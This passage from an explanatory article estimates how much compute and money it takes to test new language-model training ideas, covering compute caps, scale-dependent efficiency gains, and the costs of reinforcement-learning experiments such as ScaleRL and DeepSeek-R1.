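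If the trends continue, testing the median idea with measurable compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which would cost about $1.4 million at today's prices, and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. This forecast would be uncertain even if the trend were sure to continue, because the two ends of the confidence interval for FLOP diverge by a factor of 11 over four years. Barnett puts these levels at 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. The gap is 500-fold if Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is right.

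### Would a limit on compute have blocked these ideas?

Barnett then counted how many of the ideas researchers could have developed under a legal cap on compute. About half took less compute than training GPT-2. GPT-2's training compute is uncertain, but 18 of the 36 ideas fit under the low estimate of 10²¹ FLOP, and 23 fit under the high estimate of 5 × 10²¹. About half also fit within the capacity of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that American export controls on chips were unlikely to do so in rival countries.

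Under a cap of 10²¹ FLOP, researchers could have run the published experiments for 15 of the 22 ideas from before 2023, but for only 3 of the 14 from 2023 onward. Barnett accepts that caps at the levels projected for 2028 might slow progress.

The result for hardware is weaker because Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 ideas, and the 13 without them include 9 of the 11 that took the most FLOP. A few chips can run a large experiment given enough time, but eight H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than a year to run the Chinchilla experiments.

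However, researchers under a cap would probably find ways to use less compute. They could train smaller models, stop unpromising runs earlier and choose less compute-intensive ideas, so counting past experiments overstates how much research a cap would block.

### What the count leaves out

Barnett counts only experiments reported in papers, and failures often go unpublished. How much this matters depends on when ideas fail. In the invented optimiser programme, the small and medium runs cost about $1,050 and the final pair $33,700. If researchers try ten ideas and drop nine before the final pair, the failures add only 27% to the cost of the one that works. If all ten reach the final pair and only one works, the total is ten times the cost of testing that idea alone.

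Leaving out failures makes a successful idea look like it took less compute than it did. It probably also overstates the average compute used to try an idea, because many failures end after a few small runs.

The count also omits most of the later work that shows whether an idea holds up at larger scale. Two ideas appear on the list twice, which gives some sense of how much is missing. The original paper on fill-in-the-middle, a way of training models to supply a missing passage, used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek's later validation used 8.6 × 10²². Multi-token prediction took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP originally and another 1.7 × 10²³ when DeepSeek tested its own version. DeepSeek's tests brought the total to 2.3 times the original figure for fill-in-the-middle and 1.4 times for multi-token prediction. Other developers may have repeated the work without publishing it.

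Barnett also leaves out the earlier research that each idea builds on, and ideas that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind developed for their own models and kept secret. These companies often work at the largest scales, so their tests probably take more compute than the published ones, though outsiders can't check. Leaving out post-training may instead make the average too high, because post-training generally used much less compute than pre-training when Barnett wrote, and its experiments may have been smaller too. Barnett warned that this could change as companies spent more on reinforcement learning.

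Most of these omissions make the compute behind a successful idea look too small. Many experiments, like DataDecide's, also use chips inefficiently, so the dollar figures are probably even further below the true cost.

### Kimi Linear and hyper-connections

The same arithmetic works for papers that came out after Barnett's. In October 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a new kind of attention called Kimi Delta Attention. Full attention, the ordinary kind, compares each new token with every earlier one, so the model must store data about all of them. Kimi Delta Attention keeps a memory of fixed size and corrects it as each token arrives. *Kimi Linear* compared a model that mixes layers of both kinds with one that uses only full attention. With the same training recipe, the mixed model did better on every task evaluated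 and cut the stored data by up to 75%.

The model in *Kimi Linear* has 48 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. Each comparison run used 1.4 trillion tokens, so by the 6× rule it took 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, or about $35,000. Moonshot's flagship at the time used 32 billion parameters per token and 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), so it took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same rule. Each comparison run took about 0.8% of the flagship's compute. That is close to the 1% for a near-frontier experiment if Moonshot's flagship is the standard, but it is only 0.005% of the estimated compute for Grok 4.

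Two months later, DeepSeek published a change to residual connections, the paths that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. An earlier idea, hyper-connections, replaces the single path with several parallel ones and lets the model learn how to mix them. The mixing can amplify the signal a little at each layer, and these increases multiply over many layers. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) restricted the mixing so that each path receives a weighted average of the others. In the paper's largest model, the restriction cut the peak amplification from about 3,000-fold to 1.6-fold. The final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary residual connections.

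The training compute of DeepSeek's flagship, DeepSeek-V3, is harder to estimate. Alpha One Index's *AI Model Training Cost Index* gives about 2.7 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. At the 15–35% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese companies, that is 1.4–3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares each company's test runs with its flagship.

| Test run | Parameters per token | Tokens | FLOP per run | Share of flagship |
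|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, small | 0.61 billion | 39 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.01% or less |
| DeepSeek, medium | 1.66 billion | 105 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 0.03–0.07% |
| DeepSeek, small but long | 0.61 billion | 1.05 trillion | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 0.1–0.3% |
| DeepSeek, large | 4.14 billion | 262 billion | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 0.2–0.5% |
| Moonshot, comparison | 3 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.5 × 10²² | 0.8% |

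DeepSeek trained three versions of the large model, one with ordinary residual connections, one with the original hyper-connections and one with the restricted ones. The runs in the table add up to about 3.0 × 10²² FLOP, or $42,000, counting two versions of each of the other models. This is 1–2% of the flagship's compute. DeepSeek's earlier tests of multi-token prediction used much more, 5–12% of the same flagship's compute. Meta's scaling-law runs for Llama 3 used a smaller share, about 0.2% of the compute of the largest Llama 3 model by Barnett's count.

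Working back from the 2028 projection on Barnett's trend, testing an idea from late 2025 would have taken about 1–2 × 10²³ FLOP. The DeepSeek runs used much less than that, and so did Moonshot's two main comparison runs, which used 5.0 × 10²² FLOP together. Two papers are too few to show that growth has slowed, especially since the compute used to test ideas from the same year on Barnett's list can differ more than a hundredfold.

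The published runs are also only part of the test. Xie and colleagues mention that large-scale training inside DeepSeek confirmed their results, but they don't give its size. DeepSeek then used the method in its next flagship model, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. The larger version of that model uses 49 billion parameters per token, so each trillion tokens of its training takes about 45 times as much compute as the largest published test run. DeepSeek probably ran a pilot bigger than the published runs before committing to the change.

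It took a fairly large published run to expose the problem with the original hyper-connections. In the large model, the loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 of 50,000 training steps. By then the run had used 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than the entire published compute for 19 of Barnett's 36 ideas.

Moonshot's idea went through more later tests. Moonshot trained its released versions on 5.7 trillion tokens, according to its *Kimi Linear* model page. That takes 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3.4% of the flagship's compute. The run produced a usable model, so it is debatable how much of its compute should count as testing the idea.

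Other researchers tested Kimi Delta Attention with far less compute. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) compares it with similar designs in models of 350 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens. Each run takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and costs about $44. Kimi Delta Attention reached the lowest loss when combined with an optimiser called Muon. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports another developer's tests in models with 5–15 billion parameters, where it lowered the loss by about 0.02 compared with a rival design and raised mathematics scores by 2–6 percentage points. That developer adopted it, and Moonshot now uses it in 69 of the 93 layers of its much larger *Kimi K3*. A count like Barnett's would include only the original paper and leave out these later tests.

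### A $13 million paper

A study can also use a lot of compute by training a very large number of models. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), Everett, Xiao and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied how the learning rate and other settings should change as a model gets wider. *Tensor Programs V* had used a set of rules for this called muP, which Yang and Hu had introduced in an earlier paper. Everett's team compared muP with three alternatives, using three optimisers, 14 model sizes of up to 26.8 billion parameters and more than a dozen learning rates.

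Testing each of those combinations once takes more than 2,000 runs. The rules also depend on how closely a model's parameters become aligned with its data during training, and the team tried several assumptions about that. In total, it trained tens of thousands of models.

An engineer later estimated the paper's cost at about $13 million, using many approximations. That would pay for roughly 5–9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on price and utilisation, which is more than ten times the figure for any idea on Barnett's list. The estimate is also more than twice the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported spending on training compute for its model, according to Fortune (2025), though Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said DeepSeek's figure seemed to cover only the final training run.

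The total was high because of the number of combinations. The individual runs were cheap by comparison, averaging $650 each if there were 20,000 models and less if there were more.

The team tried so many combinations of optimiser and rules because the assumptions in earlier work would often have excluded the best choice, so a smaller study that relied on them could have missed it. All four sets of rules allowed researchers to carry settings from small models to large ones, and the standard rules worked better than muP when combined with a new way of setting the learning rate for each layer. A company that uses only one optimiser and one set of rules would need about a twelfth of the runs, which would cost about $1 million.

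## Which ideas show their worth only at large scale?

The median idea on Barnett's list took about $3,900 of compute to test. A result from such a small test is useful only if it still holds in a model thousands of times larger. Some ideas save the same percentage of compute at every size, so a test at one size is enough. Others save more as models grow, and a few of these do nothing for a small model or make it worse.

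### Two ideas on one ladder

An idea that saves the same percentage of compute at every scale shifts the whole scaling curve sideways, while one whose percentage saving grows with scale makes the curve steeper. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, call a constant saving scale-invariant and a changing one scale-dependent.

In the invented ladder for a 100-billion-parameter model, the new optimiser had a compute efficiency of 1.15 at every size. Suppose the company is also considering a new architecture that matches the old recipe at 1 billion parameters but has a scaling-law exponent b of −0.105 instead of −0.1. The architecture's compute efficiency then rises by 12% with every tenfold increase in compute.

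| Parameters | FLOP per run | Loss, old recipe | Loss, new optimiser | Loss, new architecture | Efficiency of optimiser | Efficiency of architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.500 | 2.489 | 2.506 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| 1 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.396 | 2.387 | 2.396 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 2 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2.306 | 2.298 | 2.302 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| 4 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 2.228 | 2.221 | 2.221 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
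| 100 billion (forecast) | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.977 | 1.973 | 1.965 | 1.15 | 1.58 |

A researcher who tested both ideas only at 0.5 billion parameters would keep the optimiser and drop the architecture, which did worse than the old recipe at that size. At full size, the architecture could match the old recipe's final loss with 37% less compute, saving about $3.1 million, while the optimiser would save $1.1 million.

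### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

In 2024, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues analysed hundreds of published language models. They estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team, mostly at MIT, wanted to know which ideas were responsible.

The team began with ablations on a Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replacing modern components with older ones. Two changes stood out, each with a compute efficiency of 1.87: moving from post-norm to pre-norm, and replacing SGD, an older optimiser, with AdamW. Rotary embeddings, a newer way of encoding word order, had a compute efficiency of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) had one of 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

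These gains don't multiply. Based on separate tests of four of the changes, the modern Transformer should have been 3.43 times as efficient as one with all four old components. When the team built that older version, the modern one was only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original. An ablation measures what an idea adds to one recipe, so a company that combines the results of separate pilots can overestimate the total gain.

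The team also compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM, the architecture it replaced, which reads text one token at a time. At this small size, the Transformer was 6.28 times as efficient. Even with generous allowances for ideas the team had not tested, the total was less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

### The LSTM and the Transformer

Gundlach's team then trained both architectures at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to each. The team assumed that even unlimited compute would leave a loss of 1.9. The last column follows from the fitted exponents.

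| Architecture | Exponent b | Extra compute needed to halve the loss above 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | −0.093 | 1,700-fold |
| Transformer with four older components | −0.089 | 2,400-fold |
| LSTM | −0.067 | 31,000-fold |

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.28-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 26-fold at a loss of 4.4. According to the fitted curves, it grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The four newer components and the switch from SGD to AdamW barely changed the slope, so a small test would have measured their benefit about right.

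The team found one other scale-dependent change, a correction to the balance between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most additional compute for larger models, so that a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that parameters and text should grow by about the same factor.

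Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the correction saves, assuming the Chinchilla scaling law is correct. It gives an efficiency of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.0 at 10¹⁹, 1.8 at 10²¹ and 7.3 at 10²³. A scaling ladder that stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have shown the benefit shrinking to nothing, even though it grows again at larger scales.

All these ideas together give a 6,930-fold gain when extrapolated to the compute of 2023. The two scale-dependent changes contribute 2,700-fold, or 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold estimate is 3.2 times the team's figure, and the difference might come from better data, better tokenisers or many small improvements.

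The size of this gain is much less certain than the difference in slope. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, describes the method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". In a sensitivity analysis, Gundlach's team made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value. This analysis used a lower central estimate of 3,360-fold, and the results ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

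The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a model during training, lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, so other settings might close more of the gap. But earlier work on speech models also found a steeper slope for Transformers, so poor tuning is less likely to explain the whole difference.

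### One switch that looks like steady progress

An idea whose advantage grows with scale can make research seem more productive than it is. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that the Transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Even if developers had only made their models larger between those years, a comparison with the LSTM would suggest that their methods had improved tenfold.

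Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with no experience of training language models, guesses that other improvements to the core learning method have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or less than about 30% a year, apart from the Chinchilla correction. The guess excludes better data, methods for handling long texts and reinforcement learning. One commenter listed more than a dozen newer techniques that Gundlach's team had not tested, including the Muon optimiser. A member of the team replied that these came after the period they studied.

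Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) shows how much the measured improvement in methods depends on the size of the models compared. Gundlach estimates that methods improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that 155-fold gain also came from the switch to the Transformer.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks the paper by Gundlach and colleagues may even understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies, that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, though their estimates differ. One puts the gain at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and the other at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP.

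### The Chicago experiments

In *LLM-e Guess*, Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) look at the same question in the context of limits on chip access. They call an idea compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at low compute but brings large benefits at high compute.

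The team tested five methods on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. It trained each model for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps the versions with and without the method needed to reach the same loss. A ratio below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | XLab's classification | Efficiency, 50 million parameters | Efficiency, 110 million parameters |
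|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Foley and colleagues see the rise in the first two rows as a sign of compute-dependence. But the combined gain from the three "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and a compute-independent method should, by definition, help equally at every scale. Two sizes this close together can't show whether either trend continues.

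The efficiency figures for the larger model are also inconsistent with its losses. Both attention methods finished with a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542), so by the team's own formula their efficiency should be at least 1. Correcting the figures would strengthen the case that the methods improve with size, but the inconsistency makes the exact values hard to trust.

Another problem with using multi-query attention as an example is that it is meant to make a finished model more efficient to run. Attention normally has many "heads", each of which stores its own data about every earlier token. Multi-query attention makes the heads share one set of data, so the model needs much less memory when it generates text. Critics of the XLab work objected that the experiment measured only training loss, which nobody expected multi-query attention to improve.

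The original tests of multi-query attention had already shown its main benefit, faster output, on a small translation model. Foley and colleagues report that the time per token in the decoder, the part of the model that writes the output, fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Translation quality and training speed hardly changed.

A developer can also calculate the memory saving without training anything. A model with GPT-3's dimensions has 96 heads in each layer and stores about 9.7 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens, using 16-bit numbers. If the heads in each layer shared one set of data, it would store 0.1 gigabytes. The saving matters more for large models and long texts. The developer would still need training runs to find out whether sharing makes a large model's quality worse.

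Foley and colleagues defend the classification of multi-query attention by arguing that training efficiency improved with size in their tests, regardless of what the method does for a finished model. That is a fair reading of their definition, but multi-query attention is still weak evidence that small tests miss valuable ideas.

### Do the best ideas need near-frontier tests?

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson, a member of the XLab team, drew the stronger conclusion that compute-dependent ideas account for perhaps 99% of the total gain in efficiency, and that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If so, a company that tests only small models will miss the ideas that matter most. Some outside observers guess that developers normally validate a new training method using at least 1% of the final run's compute,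 which would mean a near-frontier experiment for every serious candidate.

By contrast, the Transformer's advantage was already obvious in the original translation experiments, though it has probably grown since. XLab's estimate that the Transformer was up to 50 times as efficient as earlier designs comes from those experiments. The larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and did about as well as a group of older models that had taken 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training it on today's chips would cost about $32.

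Other cheap inventions have also remained in use as models have grown by many orders of magnitude. By Barnett's count, developing byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens, took 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (about $13 at today's prices). AdamW took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ (about $25), and RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalisation, took 1.4 × 10²⁰ (about $190). But Barnett's list leaves out promising ideas that failed later, and good ones that researchers dropped because a small test went badly.

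Small experiments can identify an idea that helps a lot at full size, even if the large benefit isn't visible in a small model, as long as the trend is. Gundlach's final experiments found the difference in slope between the LSTM and the Transformer in three days on eight V100s. These older Nvidia chips have about an eighth of the H100's peak speed, so the same work would cost roughly $150 on H100s today, not counting earlier attempts.

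Most new ideas change the slope much less than the Transformer did, so noise matters more. In the invented ladder, the company could estimate the new architecture's slope by training it and the old recipe once each at 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. If repeated runs again have a standard deviation of 0.002 in loss, a straight extrapolation would put the architecture's full-size efficiency between about 1.2 and 2.1. Even the low end is above the optimiser's 1.15. The four runs take about 0.3% of the final run's compute, not counting the search for good settings.

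This estimate depends on the trend continuing. If the architecture's gain stopped growing at 4 billion parameters, its final efficiency would be 1.15, and the company couldn't tell this from any of the pilots. As a further check, it could do a pair of runs at 1% of the final run's compute, where the expected gap in loss is 0.010 if the trend continues and 0.006 if it has stopped. But the gap has noise of about 0.003, so the company might have to repeat the pair several times to be sure.

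The Chinchilla correction is a better argument for large tests. Its benefit didn't follow a straight trend, and Kaplan's mistake came partly from experiments that were too small. But the mistake also had two causes unrelated to scale. Kaplan's team left some parameters out of its count and used the same warm-up period, in which the learning rate gradually rises, for runs of every size. Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 because it made little difference before models became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

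Small tests can also make an idea look too good. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Filtering the training data may be one of them. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped when compute was low, but the benefit shrank as compute rose, until it was best not to filter at all.

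The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The researcher Tom Davidson has argued that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and Josephson accepts that tests on dozens or hundreds of H100s probably give enough information to identify promising compute-dependent ideas. Running a hundred H100s for a week at 40% utilisation provides about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP and costs about $34,000. An experiment of that size is small for a leading company, though large for a university. It uses nearly as much compute as one of Moonshot's comparison runs for Kimi Linear, but only about 0.1% of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

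A larger test also makes a scale-dependent idea easier to notice. Forethought imagines that nobody had yet discovered the Transformer. At today's scale, a good version might beat an LSTM 1,000-fold and a bad one 100-fold, so a researcher could hardly overlook even the bad one. In a small model, poor settings could hide the whole benefit of an idea with a smaller effect.

Some ideas can't be tested on models below a certain size. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model's successes, so if the model never solves a problem, there is nothing to reward. Ho thinks training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, even though it became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

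## What does it cost to test an idea in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material, whereas in pre-training it learns from text that already exists. The model attempts a problem, such as a competition mathematics question, and a program or another model grades the answer. Training then makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely. Testing a new idea, such as a different formula for turning rewards into parameter changes, therefore requires the compute to generate a very large number of attempts.

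### Paying for attempts

In GRPO, a widely used method from DeepSeek, the model attempts each problem several times, often 16. The method compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, then makes the attempts above the average more likely and the rest less likely.

Generating an attempt takes about a third as many operations as training on it. Writing a token requires only a forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter, while learning from it takes 6. But the model writes one token at a time, and the chips must read its parameters from memory for each one, so they spend much of their time waiting for data. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes runs on 80 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Of these, 64 only generated attempts, which made up about a quarter of the operations, and the other 16 did the training.

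Utilisation is low as a result. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% for pre-training. Utilisation also appears low in the runs by Khatri and colleagues. In each training step, a model with 8 billion parameters made 768 attempts of up to about 14,000 tokens each, and the step took about 1.5 GPU-hours. Even if every attempt ran to the limit, the GPUs would have averaged only about 5% of a GB200's peak speed.

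Grading also uses compute. *MiMo-V2.6*, a 2026 report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, attributes 43.8% of the cost of reinforcement learning for its larger model to generating attempts, 43.5% to training and 12.7% to grading. *Thomson* (2026) describes another model, whose developer set aside 32 chips just to run the model that graded the answers.

### The starting model sets the price

A reinforcement-learning test starts from a model that someone has already trained, so the researcher doesn't have to repeat pre-training. But each attempt takes more compute if the starting model is larger.

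Testing an idea on a small model can be cheap. Each run in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trained a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four H200 GPUs for 60 to 72 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $480–580, and each ablation cost about the same. The total training budget for *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trained an agent to research questions and write reports, was about $1,700. An earlier project had spent more than $30,000 to reach a similar score.

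Testing an idea costs far more on a large model. According to *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), a single training step on DeepSeek-V3.2 occupied 512 chips for about 50 minutes, or 427 chip-hours. A cut-down version of the model needed 12.8 chip-hours per step. At $2 per chip-hour, a 100-step test would cost about $85,000 on the full model and $2,600 on the cut-down one. In a similar test, cut-down versions of another DeepSeek model reproduced its main trends in reward. That makes them useful for finding faults, but it doesn't show that they would rank two competing ideas correctly.

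### What the ScaleRL study cost

The study by Khatri and colleagues is the most detailed public account of how much compute it takes to test ideas in reinforcement learning. The team, many of them at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of training models to solve mathematics problems, and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL.

It began with ablations of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each. It then reversed one choice at a time in the complete recipe, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. The table shows costs at $2 per GPU-hour, the price used for H100s, and at $4, since GB200s are faster and usually rent for more. Both prices are assumptions, not what the team paid.

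| Experiment | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 | Cost at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One early ablation | 3,500–4,000 | $7,000–8,000 | $14,000–16,000 |
| One ablation of the complete recipe | 16,000 | $32,000 | $64,000 |
| Longest run | 100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Whole study | More than 400,000 | More than $800,000 | More than $1.6 million |

The team trained the complete recipe three times to measure noise, and compared seven variants with it. Those ten runs alone took 160,000 GPU-hours, or $320,000 at the lower price.

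### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

A pre-training ladder extrapolates from small models to a large one. Khatri and colleagues mostly kept the model the same and extrapolated from the early part of a run to the rest. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems they had held back from training, and fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

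R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute increases. M is the number of GPU-hours needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For the standard ScaleRL run, A was 0.61, M was 2,542 and B was 1.92. By this curve, the model had made 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, 90% after 8,000 and 97% after 16,000. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 16,000. For the longest run, which used larger batches, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours also predicted the second half well.

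These forecasts were much easier than OpenAI's for GPT-4, which covered a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Here compute only doubled, and by the team's curve the longest run had made 93% of its gain by the halfway point. The shape of the curve still mattered, because a power law (the usual choice in pre-training) fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

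Other researchers have had less consistent results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) extended two runs to nearly twice the compute range used to fit their curves. The run trained on mathematics stayed closer to a curve with no ceiling, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened out. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that a run's ceiling can't be estimated reliably until the run starts to level off. A short test may therefore end too early to show where the ceiling is.

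### When a short test picks the wrong idea

Khatri and colleagues found several changes that looked worse at first and better later. One was letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000, which raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645 but increased M from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curves, after 4,000 GPU-hours the version with longer attempts would have made only 12% of its total gain, compared with 70% for the standard version. A researcher who compared scores at that point would have dropped the better idea. Larger batches showed the same pattern.

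Some methods also break down late in training. The team's original baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of attempts were hitting the length limit. Its version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe lasted until about 6,000 GPU-hours. A $2,000 pilot would have been too short to reveal either failure.

Noise is a problem even in the long tests. Across the three repeated runs, the estimated ceiling varied by up to 0.015 either way, so the team treated differences below 0.02 as meaningless. All seven variants fell within that margin of the complete recipe. The tests cost at least $32,000 per run but couldn't show that any of the seven choices changed the final result. The team instead compared how efficiently the variants learned. ScaleRL learned most efficiently, but the team had no firm error margin for that measure.

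The benefit of an idea also depended on the rest of the recipe. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that train the model on them run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduces the mismatch. In an early ablation, this raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In the complete recipe, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but it helped again with the larger Llama 4 Scout from Meta.

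### DeepSeek's trials before R1

DeepSeek has disclosed more than most companies about a full-size training run. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, learned to reason in long chains of intermediate steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in the version revised for *Nature*, gives the training cost, assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, trained only by reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
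| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 4 cents each. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that the $294,000 comes on top of the base model's cost of about $6 million. The figure also leaves out the experiments DeepSeek ran before the full-size run. DeepSeek first tried the method on a model with about 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and the promising results gave it the confidence to scale up. It did not say how much compute those trials took.

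Even so, a company could probably afford to test some reinforcement-learning ideas at full size. Training R1-Zero took less than 4% of the GPU-hours used to pre-train its base model. Repeating that training with one change would have cost about $200,000, compared with millions for repeating the pre-training. This advantage shrinks as companies use more compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3.

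### When a small model shows nothing

In some of its early trials, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their responses grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves, and the extra reasoning didn't lead to better answers. DeepSeek then moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters and saw large gains. A company that had tried only the two small models would have concluded that the idea didn't work.

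A weak model also wastes many attempts, because GRPO gets no training signal from a problem if all 16 attempts fail. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 1.6%, so the researcher would run 16 attempts on every problem and get a useful signal from about one problem in 60.

A model's prior training matters as well as its size. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps. It reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. A small model like this can show that the method works, but not how well it will work at full size. Even DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model reached only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero.

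Researchers can also give a small model some reasoning ability before the test. To measure the effect of rewarding answers that stay in one language, DeepSeek used a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on R1's outputs. An ablation on such a model takes a fraction of the compute needed at full size, but it can't show whether the method would produce reasoning in a model that has none.

### What carries over from pre-training

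Pre-training pilots remain useful because a better base model usually gains more from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports that pre-training loss strongly predicts performance after reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes a similar finding at the coding company Cursor. A new architecture that lowers the loss in a pilot that uses little compute will therefore probably help in reinforcement learning too.

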